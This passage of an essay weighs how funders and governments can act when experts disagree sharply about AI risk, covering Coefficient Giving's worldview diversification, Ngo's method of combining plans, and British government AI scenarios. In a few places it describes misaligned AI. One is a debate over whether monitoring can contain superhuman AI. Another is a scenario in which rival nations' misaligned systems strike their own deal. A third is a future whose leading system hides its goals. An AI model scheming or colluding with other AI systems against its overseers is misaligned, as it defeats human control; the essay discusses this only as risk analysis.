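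This works only if the best cause is no more than moderately better than the others. With the same figures, giving everything to the best cause beats splitting equally once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Open Philanthropy accepted that the argument fails when one worldview's projects look better by orders of magnitude. It did not think it was in that position, partly because intelligent people rejected each worldview despite knowing the arguments for it.

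It also argued from fairness. People with different values who do not yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. The rich person would achieve about half as much for their own cause as they could have, but the others would gain far more than the rich person gave up.

The remaining reasons are practical. A foundation with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind, and it can advise donors whose views differ from its own. If it makes several long-shot bets, it is also more likely to see one succeed, which helps it judge its own methods.

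Open Philanthropy recommended this approach only to large funders that find several worldviews highly plausible and would hit diminishing returns if they funded only one of them. It did not recommend the approach to a person giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is best.

### Coefficient Giving's practice in 2025 and 2026

The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its *Worldview Diversification* lists the four worldviews that now guide its grants. One favors measurable gains in health and wellbeing, another the prevention of global catastrophes, a third scientific and technological progress, and the fourth the welfare of animals as well as people. The foundation now thinks the strongest argument for dividing its money among worldviews is that some values have no common scale, so there is no neutral way to decide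 how much relief for hens equals a child's life. It therefore sets each worldview's share mostly by how credible it finds that worldview overall, without a precise formula.

Coefficient Giving's AI funding has grown very fast. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. As recently as that March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically during the year. It is also spending significantly more on global health and farm animals, so it has not abandoned the other worldviews, though the letter acknowledges that some budget decisions still take money from one worldview to give to another.

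Coefficient Giving also diversifies within AI. The letter describes a "diversified approach to AI giving" that doesn't rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well. One team plans for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years, while the others plan for a range of dates. Some of the AI funding also reflects a different worldview. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving program of $10–30 million, under the heading of global health and wellbeing, for work on AI's risks and benefits, with particular attention to people in poorer countries.

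The funder's history gives some support to the argument for keeping options open. Its chief executive worked on global health for years and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. By the time rapid progress in AI changed the chief executive's mind, the foundation had been funding the field for a decade. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program that now takes around 100 people at a time. The funder selected these successes itself, and they mostly support keeping a modest program in each field, which costs much less than giving each a large share.

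### From choosing among causes to choosing within AI

Coefficient Giving designed worldview diversification for dividing money among causes, and the main argument for it is much weaker within AI risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is, and probabilities can be compared on a common scale. A funder that trusted both groups in the 2023 collaboration equally could average their final median estimates of 20% and 0.12% to get about 10%. That is half the pessimists' figure but more than 80 times the optimists', so the funder would act much like a pessimist. It would need a reason not to average the estimates to justify giving the optimists' projects a large share.

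Diminishing returns still apply, but they set in at a higher level of spending than they used to. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk. Ten years later it was committing more than ten times that and said staff time was the main limit on its impact.

Projects within AI are also more likely to interfere with each other than projects in different cause areas. Distributing bed nets in Malawi has little effect on a campaign about hens in Ohio, but two AI policy groups may be lobbying the same senator about the same bill.

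### Combining plans instead of probabilities

In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason not to average. Ngo was writing about people who face several incompatible worldviews and lack the time or understanding to merge them into one. Averaging probabilities merges the worldviews too early, before anyone has used them to compare courses of action. Ngo proposed a different order:

1. Take each worldview separately and work out the whole plan that someone who held it would follow.
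2. Give each worldview a weight, according to how good its advice is likely to be for a person in your position.
3. Combine the plans, for instance by giving each a share of the budget. Another way is to imagine a parliament in which each worldview has delegates in proportion to its weight, and they vote on what to do.

One advantage is that a plan often depends little on exact probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a dangerous technology within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who thinks the chance is 90%, so an overconfident expert may still give good advice. Ngo also worried that people in a field will fall into groupthink if they all adjust their beliefs toward each other's, whereas people who keep their worldviews separate go on developing them.

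An invented example shows how the methods differ. A funder has $10 million and two options, research on controlling very capable AI and better computer security for hospitals. The pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the optimist at 0.2%. Spending the whole sum on research does one unit of good for each percentage point of risk, which is 20 units by the pessimist's estimate and 0.2 by the optimist's. Spending it on hospital security does five units whatever the risk is. Returns do not diminish, so the pessimist would put everything into research and the optimist would put everything into hospital security.

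| Weight on the optimist | Averaged chance of catastrophe | Grants if the funder averages | Grants if the funder combines plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | $10m to research | $5m to each |
| 75% | 5.15% | $10m to research | $2.5m to research, $7.5m to hospitals |
| 76% | 4.95% | $10m to hospitals | $2.4m to research, $7.6m to hospitals |

A change of one percentage point in the weight moves the whole $10 million when the funder averages, but only $100,000 when it combines plans. Nobody can set these weights to within a percentage point, which makes combining plans attractive. But at equal weights, a funder who believed the averaged figure would expect only about 7.6 units of good from the split, compared with 10.1 from research alone.

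Diminishing returns would narrow the difference, because a funder who averages would then also divide the money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that a funder who wants to do the most good should estimate how valuable projects in different areas are, and move money until the last dollar does equal good in every area. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to do this within causes and sometimes across them. Sempere's method is better where those estimates are informative. Within AI risk, they depend heavily on the disputed probability, so a funder would have to settle on a figure for it first.

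The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, mostly for work on AI, has used something close to both methods side by side. In 2025 it used twelve evaluators in three tracks, including one for people who especially value freedom and one for people who especially value fairness. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that a process that seeks consensus can neglect values that only one political side champions. The fund also created a simulated evaluator by averaging how much the twelve evaluators valued each grant.

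The two approaches favored different organizations. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the freedom track recommended about $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would have received nothing under the simulated average. The three tracks together recommended $243,000 for FAR AI, a research organization, which would have received $676,000 under the average. The comparison is rough because the evaluators differed over values as well as forecasts, and the institute may have received nothing under the average because the freedom track had already met the institute's needs. Still, a group with a few strong supporters did much better when those supporters had their own budget.

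### The dispute over deference to Yudkowsky

Ngo worked out part of this view in an online argument about how much people should defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky when making their own decisions. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of perhaps 15% or 20% but thought the exact figure mattered little. He reasoned that there are many possible projects and few good worldviews, so one can usually find projects that Yudkowsky would value highly and others would not much mind. A critic replied that everyone wants money and time, which are limited, so raising a worldview's share from 10% to 20% doubles what its supporters can do and leaves less for everyone else.

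Ngo answered that extra money would make little difference in AI alignment, because the field did not know how to use it. This claim was more plausible in 2022 than after Coefficient Giving found more than a billion dollars' worth of grants to make in a year. The critic also pointed out that people divide more than money. The weight would affect how many newcomers go to each research program and which laws a movement uses its political influence on.

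They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo wanted to judge worldviews by their advice because good forecasters can give useless advice. Someone who predicts AI progress very well but believes that nobody can influence it would get many votes in the imaginary parliament if votes depended on forecasting accuracy. The critic thought this harmless, since a forecaster who is indifferent between plans would not use the votes. Ngo replied that if the forecaster came to think one plan even slightly better than another, all those votes would go to it.

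This could easily happen with AI. An optimist who expects no catastrophe may see two alignment programs as almost equally pointless. If the optimist has half the votes and slightly prefers one program, they could still block the other, which the pessimist considers essential.

Judging advice instead of forecasts would reduce the problem, but advice is much harder to judge. The critic gave the example of Yudkowsky, who probably did good by getting people to work on alignment early, but also put some researchers off the subject, and others might have taken it up without him. Ngo accepted that people will mostly have to use forecasts as a rough guide to the quality of advice. The critic's argument was therefore stronger in practice, although Ngo had found a real flaw in simple voting.

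Another critic objected that the whole approach treats worldviews as self-contained, when most include strong claims about only a few things. The critic argued that where two worldviews clash, people should find out why each has worked elsewhere and which one fails in this case, and admit that they don't know until they have done so. Ngo agreed that this is better when people can do it. The 2023 collaboration suggests that people often can't resolve disagreements about AI this way, and a funder who has to allocate money this year must choose anyway.

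### Trades between worldviews

Two people with different worldviews can often both do better if each gives up something they value less for something they value more. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist jointly control two budgets, one for alignment research and one for helping clinics adopt AI. The pessimist values full control of the research budget at 10 units and full control of the clinic budget at 1. The optimist values them the other way around. If they split each budget in half, each gets 5.5 units by their own estimate. If the pessimist takes the whole research budget and the optimist takes the whole clinic budget, each gets 10.

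Trading also helps when a forecaster is nearly indifferent. The optimist who only slightly prefers one alignment program to another would give up votes on that choice in return for a little more say over the clinics.

Pessimists tend to expect the danger much sooner than optimists do, so they want money sooner. This makes another kind of trade possible, in which the optimists lend the pessimists most of this decade's budget and get a larger share of later budgets in return.

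Such loans are hard to enforce. When repayment comes due, the borrowers may have found a new emergency that they consider more important than their promise. If the borrowed money makes their field look successful, the funder may also permanently raise the borrowers' share, so the loan would end up reducing the lenders' own share. Bets are hard to enforce too. The optimists might agree to give up money now and receive more back if rapid AI progress does not arrive, but in that case donors may have lost interest in AI and left the losers unable to pay.

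A single foundation can enforce a bargain between its own departments, but the bargain is imaginary and depends on whoever runs the foundation remembering it. A real transfer that looks like repayment from one worldview to another can also have a quite different motive. In October 2026, the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive any shares Coefficient Giving gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The stated reason is that Coefficient Giving wants no financial interest in companies affected by its policy work.

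### Who sets the weights

All these methods need someone to decide how much each worldview counts. Open Philanthropy planned for staff to contribute judgments on the main questions, and for the funders of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to make the final decision. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn decides how far to rely on each evaluator. The fund expected its freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2–4 million each in 2025, but the freedom track ended with $13.99 million and the fairness track with $1.8 million.

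A donor who divides money among worldviews by credibility must still judge how credible each side is, and optimists and pessimists about AI risk will disagree about that too. Past accuracy doesn't yet help much in judging credibility, as the forecasting tournament showed. But dividing the money does make a misjudgment less harmful. A donor who should have given the pessimists 60% but gave them 40% has still funded their best projects.

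A funder may also do a poor job of representing a view that nobody on its staff holds. Most people who choose a career in AI safety grantmaking think the danger is serious, so if they manage an "optimist's share" of the money, they may spend it on what a pessimist imagines an optimist would want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund addresses this problem by recruiting evaluators who hold the values in question. A funder could handle differences in forecasts the same way, by giving a committed optimist a budget to spend.

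### One large funder or several

In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. The adviser had heard grantees ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. When one funder dominates, its blind spots can become the whole field's, and many grantees have nowhere else to go if it suffers a scandal or loses its money. Grantees learned this when the FTX Foundation, a much smaller part of the field, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The adviser also runs a fund that could gain if more donors spread their money, and acknowledged this conflict of interest.

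The adviser wrote that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. That is roughly right for most other funders. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. But Longview Philanthropy is catching up. The total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year.

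If any one of several independent funders can pay for a project, a harmful project can go ahead with the support of only the most enthusiastic funder, and the chance of this rises with the number of funders. The adviser replied that this risk is much lower with a few large funders who share their assessments than with hundreds, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. This reply is persuasive for two or three funders, provided that they do share their assessments.

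Adding funders also does not guarantee more worldviews. New foundations may hire from the same small group of grantmakers, and their money may come from the same source. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI, as do those of the AI company employees who are expected to become large donors. A crash in AI shares could hit nearly all of these funders at once.

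The organizations that receive the money may also lack variety. Leicht's *The Flood* describes AI safety advocacy in Washington as a handful of organizations that mostly think alike about tactics. A new donor who wanted to back a different approach would have few groups to fund, and Leicht urges donors to build a wider set of groups before new money arrives. If two large funders paid the same five organizations, those organizations would be better able to withstand losing one funder, but worldviews that none of the five represents would benefit little.

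### When projects undo each other

Dividing money works worst when each side pays to defeat the other. Suppose a funder gives $5 million to a pessimist, who lobbies for a law requiring a license to release powerful AI models, and $5 million to an optimist, who lobbies against it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the $10 million changes nothing. Both sides would do better to spend the money on almost anything they both consider worthwhile, such as hospital security, even if it is neither side's first choice. Even when the sides don't conflict, splitting the money can do worse than backing one project that both rate highly.

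Ngo was willing to fund costly projects that only Yudkowsky's worldview favors, as long as they would do little harm according to other worldviews. If funders followed this rule, it would stop the two lobbying campaigns. It would also block many of the projects each side cares about most, because pessimists see danger in some ordinary AI development and optimists see danger in strict controls.

For all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to support a bill, Ngo suggested that each worldview's advocates put their influence into the areas they consider most important. Whoever puts the most influence into an area then decides everything in it. The pessimists might set the funder's position on licensing, while the optimists set its position on AI in medicine. This prevents the funder from working against itself, but the losers in each area have to accept a policy they may think is harmful.

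Careers are even harder to divide than lobbying budgets. A researcher can't usefully alternate between working as a pessimist and working as an optimist. Ngo thought deference should play a much smaller part in choosing work than in giving money, and was most excited about people who act on their own strong worldviews.

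## Acting on a single worldview

A researcher who spends a career on controlling superhuman AI has committed to one worldview. Some writers think funders and governments should also commit to one. The pessimists among them argue that the measures everyone can accept would leave the main danger in place. The optimists argue that the measures pessimists want would do serious harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

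### Why pessimists distrust the shared measures

Narayanan and Kapoor compare controlling AI to stopping phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. The best defenses against phishing are filters that catch suspicious messages, browsers that block malicious websites, and training for users, rather than restrictions on what people can write. Auditors and monitoring software could likewise catch an AI system doing something dangerous, whatever its goals.

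AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply accepts that control is suitable for systems close to human ability. But it argues that ordinary computer security works only because it can assume that the attacker has limited resources, the spam filter isn't secretly on the attacker's side, and the courts will survive the attack. An intelligence agency facing a rival state can't assume any of this, so it also checks whether its own employees are spies. The group thinks a superhuman AI would be more like the rival state, and that the only good defense is to make sure it doesn't want to harm people.

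The same reasoning weakens the case for resilience, because defenders will also rely increasingly on AI. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China use misaligned systems to defend against each other, and the two systems make their own deal.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, with 2 percentage points coming from systems near human ability and 18 from superhuman ones. If the shared measures eliminate the first risk but do not reduce the second, the chance of catastrophe is still 18%.

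Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a more extreme position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it part by part. Developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but their methods would have to work the first time on a system able to overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt and think no set of audits could replace it.

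People with milder views also doubt that current safeguards will keep working. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he expects better training methods to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) describes the best available plan as gradually improving today's alignment and monitoring methods and hoping for the best.

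All of these are judgments about systems nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite judgment in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Tests on weaker models can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect control to be useful for those models.

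If the pessimists are right about superhuman AI, the shared measures are not enough, but people could still adopt them. The AI Futures Project agrees. It thinks even mediocre control gives people more time, and it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". It disagrees with them about what to do when reducing one risk makes another worse or slows the economy. It reads them as resolving such conflicts by not worrying too much about existential risk. The case against compromise is strongest in these conflicts, and when a shared measure uses up money or political attention that a stronger one needs.

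### Why optimists reject drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay that the two worldviews sometimes call for opposite policies. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and make society less resilient. Making models freely available would spread power and help people adapt, but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is near.

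Some of the downsides would affect everyone, even if superintelligence never arrived. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a conference panel where the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The AI Futures Project denies that it wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects the companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would start with rules for those companies and treaties between governments. Such rules could also reduce the concentration of power. This answers the worry about market concentration well, at least for the next few years, but it is a weaker answer to Hodak because a lasting ban would have to cover smaller developers once they could afford the same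 training.

The group also points out that rules against bias, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, rest on controversial beliefs too. This is a fair objection to the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor state it, but not to a more modest version, which holds that the more a law restricts people, the more widely acceptable its justification should be.

### Whether a middle position makes sense

Even if each worldview's preferred policy is very bad under the other, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a safer position in between. In their guide, they describe the two worldviews as different accounts of how technology changes society, and warn that mixing them can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". In one account, a sufficiently capable AI can overcome the obstacles in its path, while in the other, most of those obstacles don't depend on how capable it is. They add that if they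 are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

But the same guide allows a middle position. It explains that the economic argument, that AI will spread slowly, is largely separate from the safety argument, that people can control AI without aligning it. Someone can consistently accept the first without accepting the second. That person would expect decades of gradual change in offices and hospitals but still worry about what a superhuman system might do when it arrived.

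People can also be unsure which account is right without mixing the two. A hiker who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous can sensibly leave it alone without believing that it is half poisonous. The guide itself treats agreement on policy as more important than agreement on beliefs. So the difficulty of blending the worldviews is a reason to work out each one's plan separately, as Ngo recommended, but not to follow only one.

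Compromise is harder to defend when a partial measure does most of the harm of a full one but brings few of its benefits. For example, a licensing law might be strict enough to drive small companies out of the market but too weak to stop a determined developer. An optimist would object to the resulting concentration of power and a pessimist to the lack of protection, so both might prefer either a stronger law or none.

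### The argument from stakes

Some pessimists would act on their worldview even if they thought it was probably wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that a certain government measure would prevent, and a 90% chance that the measure would only waste money and delay some useful products. Taking the measure is the better bet if the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as the waste and delay. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) reasons this way about regulation, and calls the stakes of too much "minuscule" compared with the stakes of too little.

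The AI Futures Project makes a related argument against how Narayanan and Kapoor treat "speculative" risks, which are risks that may turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. Two sets of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The group thinks people should act on their best guess about such risks, and should not treat something as safe just because they are very unsure whether it is dangerous.

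The main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, and "base-raters", who thought that the world seldom changes so fast. Cowen linked the base-raters' habit to research on superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration. The growthers were right about COVID-19. One case picked in hindsight can't show which habit is better in general, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But the argument relies only on the narrower point about uncertainty, which is sound.

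The argument from stakes is less decisive when the other side also claims enormous stakes. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, a pause would probably end the investment boom behind recent progress, and restarting would be difficult. If humanity could lose its future either by pausing or by not pausing, the choice depends on how likely each disaster is, which people already disagreed about.

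The two dangers are not equally convincing, though. KatjaGrace thinks people are unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology for an extremely long time. Even by wolajacy's account, cheaper and faster computer chips would continue to advance AI after the investment stopped. That sounds more like a long delay than a permanent loss, although the delay would be harmful if AI could have cured diseases in the meantime.

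Critics also worry that the argument has no limit. If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, someone who describes a vast enough disaster can demand any sacrifice to prevent it, even if its chance of happening is one in a trillion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

This objection is weak when the probability is 10%. People ordinarily insure against risks even as small as the skeptics' median of 0.12%. The objection is more serious for a single grant, which might change the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million. Nobody can estimate such a small number reliably, and multiplying it by the value of humanity's whole future can make almost any project look worthwhile. A funder can reasonably ask for evidence that a project would work before paying for it.

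### Kokotajlo and Erdil on what to do next

Two people can agree that the stakes are enormous and still disagree about drastic action. In November 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They differed mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

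They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a sensible plan under either figure. They thought the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil thought it was too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives one possible reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

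A 20% chance persuaded Erdil that the world needs a plan, but not that it should stop now. Timing matters as well as stakes, as does the discussion's other main disagreement, over how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. The agreement is encouraging, but Erdil is not typical of the optimists. Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's differ by a factor of about three, far less than the gap between the two groups' medians in the 2023 collaboration.

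### The argument from influence

People may also act on a worldview because their work would matter more if that worldview were true. If AI transforms society by 2028, few people will have had time to prepare, so one more researcher could make a difference. If it happens after 2040, governments and thousands of other researchers will probably be working on the problem too. A researcher might therefore plan for the early date while thinking it unlikely.

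tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, puts rough numbers on this. The calculation starts with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how the most important decisions about AI will be spread over time. It multiplies each share by how much influence a person's work would have in that period, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Influence multiplier | Weighted share |
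|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose a student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make their later work 40% more effective. The degree is worth taking according to the first column of percentages, but not according to the last, because then the student would be in class during the period that counts most.

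The result depends heavily on the multipliers, which tlevin says may be "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. If the first multiplier were 1.5 instead of 3, the weighted share for the years before 2029 would be 28%. If influence were three times as great after 2036 and a third as great before 2029, the share would be 3%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives several reasons for smaller multipliers. With more time, people can raise money, train researchers and learn which approaches work. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. The main reason is that a sudden early transition makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power.

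At the top of that range, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this, and so should focus on the early date. Funders probably should not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought favors dates more than ten years away. Forethought calls this a rough research note, but the reasoning is enough to show that the argument from influence supports different dates for different people.

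Work has the most influence where the outcome is in doubt, so the most pessimistic worldview isn't automatically the best one to act on. If catastrophe is 99% likely, as Yampolskiy thinks, one more researcher will probably change very little.

People who plan for one possible world may also forget that it was only an assumption. A researcher who gives the early date a 15% chance but spends all their savings and turns down training will probably face the following decades with less money and less skill. Estimates also change quickly. During 2025 Kokotajlo adopted a later date for strong AGI, but by November 2026 thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027. These are different milestones, but someone who rearranged their career around each estimate would have changed direction twice in under two years.

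### Specialisation and crowding

Expertise takes years to build, so a field may do better if each researcher commits to one worldview than if everyone divides their time among several. A hundred researchers can cover several worldviews even if each works on only one. This is a good reason for an individual to commit to one worldview, provided that others commit to different ones.

People who read the same arguments may all make the same choice. If a hundred researchers see the table above and each works on the period with the largest weighted share, all hundred will prepare for the years before 2029, although the table gives those years only 44% of the weight. The last few will probably add much less than they could elsewhere. They would do better to find out what the others are doing and choose the work that most needs more people. tlevin is not sure that the field's present distribution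 is far from the one the table implies. If the two are close, a newcomer has no general reason to choose the early years.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* describes how acting on a single worldview can go wrong. Many newcomers come to believe that powerful AI is near and very dangerous, and drop their other plans for projects that might produce results soon. Many of them lack the research experience to contribute much in that time. They may have more influence later, after some training, even if an experienced colleague is right to concentrate on the next two years.

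### Individuals, funders and governments

An individual who commits to the worldview they find most convincing poses a limited risk to everyone else. If that worldview is wrong, the field loses one person's work, while people with other views continue theirs. A small donor is in much the same position, and can put all their donations into work based on a neglected worldview because larger donors fund the others.

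A dominant funder can't rely on others in this way. Coefficient Giving is so much larger than most other AI safety funders that its choices largely determine which jobs exist. If it funded only projects that assume powerful AI by 2028, a researcher specialising in anything else would struggle to find a paid job. Individuals can therefore specialise safely only while the main funder supports several kinds of specialist.

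A government has even more reason to be careful, because people who reject the worldview behind its laws still have to obey them. The optimists' point about legitimacy is therefore much more persuasive against a national ban than against a researcher's decision to spend a career arguing for one.

Pessimists can reply that a government that waits for reasonable people to agree may wait too long. The AI Futures Project gives the example of antibiotics, which earlier generations could have prescribed more sparingly before so many bacteria became resistant. Governments also face some choices in which they can't follow both sides. A country can pay for both alignment research and hospital security, but it can't both allow and forbid the same training run. In such cases it has to act as one side recommends, at least for now, and it needs to know what evidence should make it change course.

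## Planning for several futures and adapting as they unfold

A government that has to follow one side's advice for now can still prepare to change course. It can work out how well a law or budget would work if AI progress stalled, or if AI overtook human experts within three years, and decide in advance what evidence would make it switch. One way to do this is scenario planning, in which planners describe several contrasting but plausible futures and test each plan against all of them, without having to estimate how likely each one is.

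Scenario planners work out what people should do if something happens, rather than forecasting how likely it is. This makes scenario planning attractive when optimists and pessimists can't agree on probabilities. Both can discuss what a health service would need if AI did most office work, even if one of them thinks that is very unlikely.

### How planners build scenarios

In a review for the research group Convergence Analysis, Katzke (2024) recommended scenario planning for AI partly because AI forecasts had a poor record. According to one analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasters only narrowly beat chance.

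Planners begin by choosing parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which policy is best. Common choices for AI are when human-level systems will arrive and how hard alignment will be. They then give each parameter a few possible values, and each combination of values is one future. Three arrival dates and three levels of difficulty make nine futures.

They look at combinations of parameters because one can change the importance of another. Many people who worry about AI would rather wait 20 years for human-level systems than five, because that leaves more time to make them safe. But if alignment turns out to be easy, they might prefer five, since everyone would get the benefits sooner.

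The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. The Convergence Analysis review puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations in their study of how well EU competition law would work as AI develops. They assessed each parameter separately, which made the work manageable but lost most of the interactions between parameters. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 parameters, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts how each parameter would turn out, then used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers.

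Shortcuts like this make planning depend on forecasting again, because the four scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts. Planners who prune by hand also have to decide which combinations are too implausible to keep, and people with different worldviews would keep different ones. Most strategies will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so after choosing scenarios, planners must still judge which are more likely or find a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities.

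### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how much countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that the team left out government interventions so that policymakers could use the scenarios to test their own.

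The update, Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. It has six uncertainties, because the effect on jobs is now separate from how widely people use AI. It again has five futures for 2030:

- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028 and the AI market suffers a correction. Many people use AI, but organisations give it little autonomy, and the economy gains little.
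- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows here too, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses benefit, and so do criminals, whose attacks generally outpace defences.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could, but people stay involved in most decisions. The economy booms, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards.
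- **Transformation Economy:** AI is equally capable, but firms use it to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels in Britain, while most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off:** AI automates its own development and outperforms experts at nearly everything. The leading system has hidden goals, and people have given it control of critical systems during an arms race.

The office scores each future from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale is relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

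| Future | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios leave out some important combinations. The only future with top capability also has the lowest possible security and cooperation, so the set can't be used to plan what Britain should do if superhuman AI arrives and behaves well. No future combines high capability with low adoption either. The Government Office for Science admits that this could happen, for example if laws and organisational habits hold AI back, but its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will spread further. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal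 technology allows for rapid progress with slow effects on society, so one of the optimists' main possibilities has no scenario of its own.

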